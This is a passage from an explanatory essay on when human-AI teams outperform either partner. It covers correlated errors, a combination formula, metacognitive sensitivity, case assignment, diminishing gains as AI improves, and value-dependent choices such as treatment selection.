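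The model estimates the correlation between the two partners' underlying confidence in each label. It was about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers, but only about 0.4 for a person and a classifier. Some photos that nearly every classifier got wrong were easy for all six people who saw them, and the reverse also happened.

A formula in the paper turns these correlations into accuracy. Let h and m be the strength of the person's and the AI's signal, meaning how far the right label stands out from the wrong ones in units of noise. With a correlation of ρ, the strength of the best combination is

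r = √((h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²))

For a yes-or-no question, strength r gives an accuracy of Φ(r/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AI that is right 80% of the time has a strength of 1.19. Adding a second, equally accurate AI with a correlation of 0.7 raises accuracy to 81.9%. Adding an equally accurate person with a correlation of 0.4 instead raises it to 84.3%. With the same correlation of 0.4, a person who is right only 75% of the time raises it to 82.1%, still slightly more than the second AI does.

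A person who differs from the AI can therefore make up for being somewhat less accurate, but not much less. If the person is right 70% of the time, the pair reaches 80.7%, and the second AI is the better addition. Steyvers and colleagues saw the same limit. In their data, pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest classifier, did not always beat pairing two people.

Nobody in this study saw the AI's answers, so the gains show what a computer could achieve by combining two independent judgements. The correlation of 0.4 also comes from classifiers trained on labelled photos, whereas language models learn from what people write. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that scientists and AI may agree because both rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

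### Information the AI lacks

A doctor who has examined the patient may know something missing from the AI's data. Comparing overall accuracy can't show whether this is so, because a doctor can have extra information and still be less accurate than the AI. Alur and colleagues devised a test for such expertise that compares cases the AI cannot tell apart.

Suppose 100 pairs of patients have identical records, and one patient in each pair turns out to be seriously ill. An AI that sees only the records must give both patients in a pair the same risk. If doctors rate the ill patient as riskier in 65 of the pairs, they are probably using information outside the records, since guessing would do this well only about 0.2% of the time. Alur and colleagues applied this method to emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding and found that physicians did use information that a standard screening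 score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians.

The hybrid also has to use its information well. In a 2023 experiment, Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical context. The context improved diagnoses, but the predictions did not on average. One reason, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also cites, is that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight when it was right.

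A hybrid can avoid this by letting the person supply information and the AI decide. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and told it which features mattered. The AI then made the assessment and was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the therapists' input and 75% for the therapists alone. In most hybrids the person makes the final decision, and those hybrids usually do worse than the AI alone when it is ahead by 12 points, as it was here.

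### Knowing when to override

To use any of these advantages, someone has to tell which partner is right in a given case. Confidence can help if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, call this property metacognitive sensitivity. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance is 50% if confidence is useless for telling them apart and 100% if it separates them perfectly.

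Sensitivity is different from calibration, which measures whether, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A designer can often fix poor calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores, but this cannot improve sensitivity because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

The following example uses their formula. A person is right in 80% of cases, whatever the AI's confidence, and a rule always picks the answer that is more likely to be right:

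| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 82.3% |
| 70% | 90% | 87.5% |

The hybrid scores five points higher with the less accurate AI, because that AI's confidence shows when to ignore it. Li and Steyvers also found such reversals in real data when they paired people's answers to the distorted photos with those of 20 versions of the classifiers. The example is optimistic, because cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too.

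This study also used a rule to make the choice, and people seem to use confidence less well. In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by an average of 0.12 in experiments that showed the AI's confidence and 0.29 in those that did not, but the difference was not significant.

### Assigning each case to one partner

If a rule can predict which partner is more likely to be right, the person does not need to see every case. In the example with the less accurate AI, the AI would answer 54% of the cases, with 94% accuracy, and the person would answer the rest.

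Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI learned to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify them. The AI kept the images on which it predicted it would do better and passed the rest to the person. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) mentions a system that extends the idea by choosing among several human experts for each case.

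With an option set, the person can get a case wrong that the AI would have got right, as clinicians did when they rejected corrections. An assignment rule prevents this in the cases it gives to the AI, but the person can't correct the AI when it is confidently wrong. Assignment also saves the person time on those cases, while an option set requires them to decide every case.

The two methods also have different maximum accuracies. Assignment can succeed only if at least one partner would be right alone. With the accuracies in Hemmer's experiment and independent errors, this happens in 1 − 0.33 × 0.25, or about 92%, of cases. An option set can succeed whenever it contains the right answer, even if neither partner would have ranked it first. An AI whose first choice is right 75% of the time might have the right answer among its top three in 95% of cases. A person who chooses well from that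 list could then beat any assignment rule, but someone who chooses poorly would do better with assignment.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists learn to use predictions better, a hospital should usually give each case to either the AI or a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. That conclusion depends on how people currently use a single prediction, and it may not hold for a well-designed set of options. Compulsory conformal sets already combine dividing cases between the AI and the person with giving the person AI help. The AI decides the case when the set contains one answer, and the person chooses from the set when it contains several.

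Dividing the work does not guarantee a gain, because the AI may be given the part that people do better. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues, an AI summarised posts and people edited the summaries. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, above the AI's 4.7 but below the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

### What happens as the AI improves

The formula by Steyvers and colleagues also shows how much a person could still add to a stronger AI. The next table assumes yes-or-no questions, a person who is right 80% of the time and a correlation that stays at 0.4:

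| AI alone | Best combination | Gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.3% | 4.3 points |
| 85% | 87.2% | 2.2 points |
| 90% | 90.8% | 0.8 points |
| 95% | 95.1% | 0.1 points |

The gain reaches zero when the AI is right about 98% of the time, where the person's signal is 0.4 times as strong as the AI's. The weight on a weaker forecaster falls to zero under the same condition. If the correlation rose to 0.7, the gain with an AI that is right 85% of the time would fall from 2.2 points to 0.3. An AI that learns to reason more like people could therefore become a less useful partner even if its accuracy stayed the same.

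These gains assume that people combine their own information with the AI's perfectly. Real people make mistakes, so their contribution turns negative at a lower level of AI ability. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a range of AI ability within which the hybrid can beat both the person and the AI. Above that range, people misuse the AI's advice often enough that using the AI alone works better. If the person's and the AI's information overlap a great deal, the range also has a lower limit, below which the harm from misusing the advice outweighs its small benefit. More overlap narrows the range from both ends.

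The 2026 evidence fits this pattern for tasks with a correct answer. In *AutoAnalysis*, the AI clearly outperformed people on decision tasks and roughly matched them on creation tasks. Hybrids gained more over the person alone when the AI was ahead, as in 2024. In the wildfire game, where the person saw nothing that the AI did not, the best hybrid improved on the AI by only about 2%. In the sepsis experiment, where the AI was weaker than the physicians, the hybrid scored above both.

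The gains need not shrink, however. The calculation holds the person's information fixed, but a doctor who learns to look for information the AI has not seen can contribute more than one who rereads the same scan. If the AI's data later include that information, the advantage disappears unless someone still has to collect it. The therapists in Lee's experiment contributed this way when they provided input to a decision that the AI then made.

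Rare errors may also be a reason to keep people involved after they stop improving average accuracy or start to lower it. That depends on whether people can recognise such errors, and someone who sees one serious mistake in a thousand cases gets little practice.

### When the chooser's values define the best option

The better choice of career, home or treatment can depend on what the chooser cares about, so an AI may predict every outcome correctly and still recommend the wrong option.

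Suppose one treatment extends life more, another has fewer side effects, and 70% of patients would prefer the first if they knew all the facts. An AI with perfect forecasts but no information about the patient recommends the first to everyone and is right for 70%. Patients who decide alone know what they want but misjudge the facts, so only 80% choose the treatment that suits them. If patients tell the AI what matters to them and it applies this to its forecasts, nearly all of them could get the right treatment. Asking each patient one question about priorities could greatly improve the AI's recommendations, but better forecasts would not change them.

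In such a choice, the person defines success rather than correcting errors. A referee of the 2024 meta-analysis made a related point with an extreme example: COVID-19 lockdowns improved some measures of the climate, but few people would want an AI to confine them for that reason. In response, the researchers added conflicts with human values to their reasons for studying augmentation.

The meta-analyses cannot show how large this contribution is, because they compare scores on measures that researchers chose, and those measures rarely include a person's own values. The average of −0.35 is therefore not evidence that people should leave personal choices to an AI.

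An AI could also learn someone's values from their history, as the personalised agents of Matz and colleagues tried to do with films and books. People may then need to state less, at least for routine choices where their past behaviour reflects what they want. This works less well when someone wants to change or faces a decision unlike any they have made before. People may also fail to state preferences the AI needs. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants expected GPT-4o to choose much as they would, and someone who believes that has little reason to explain what they want.
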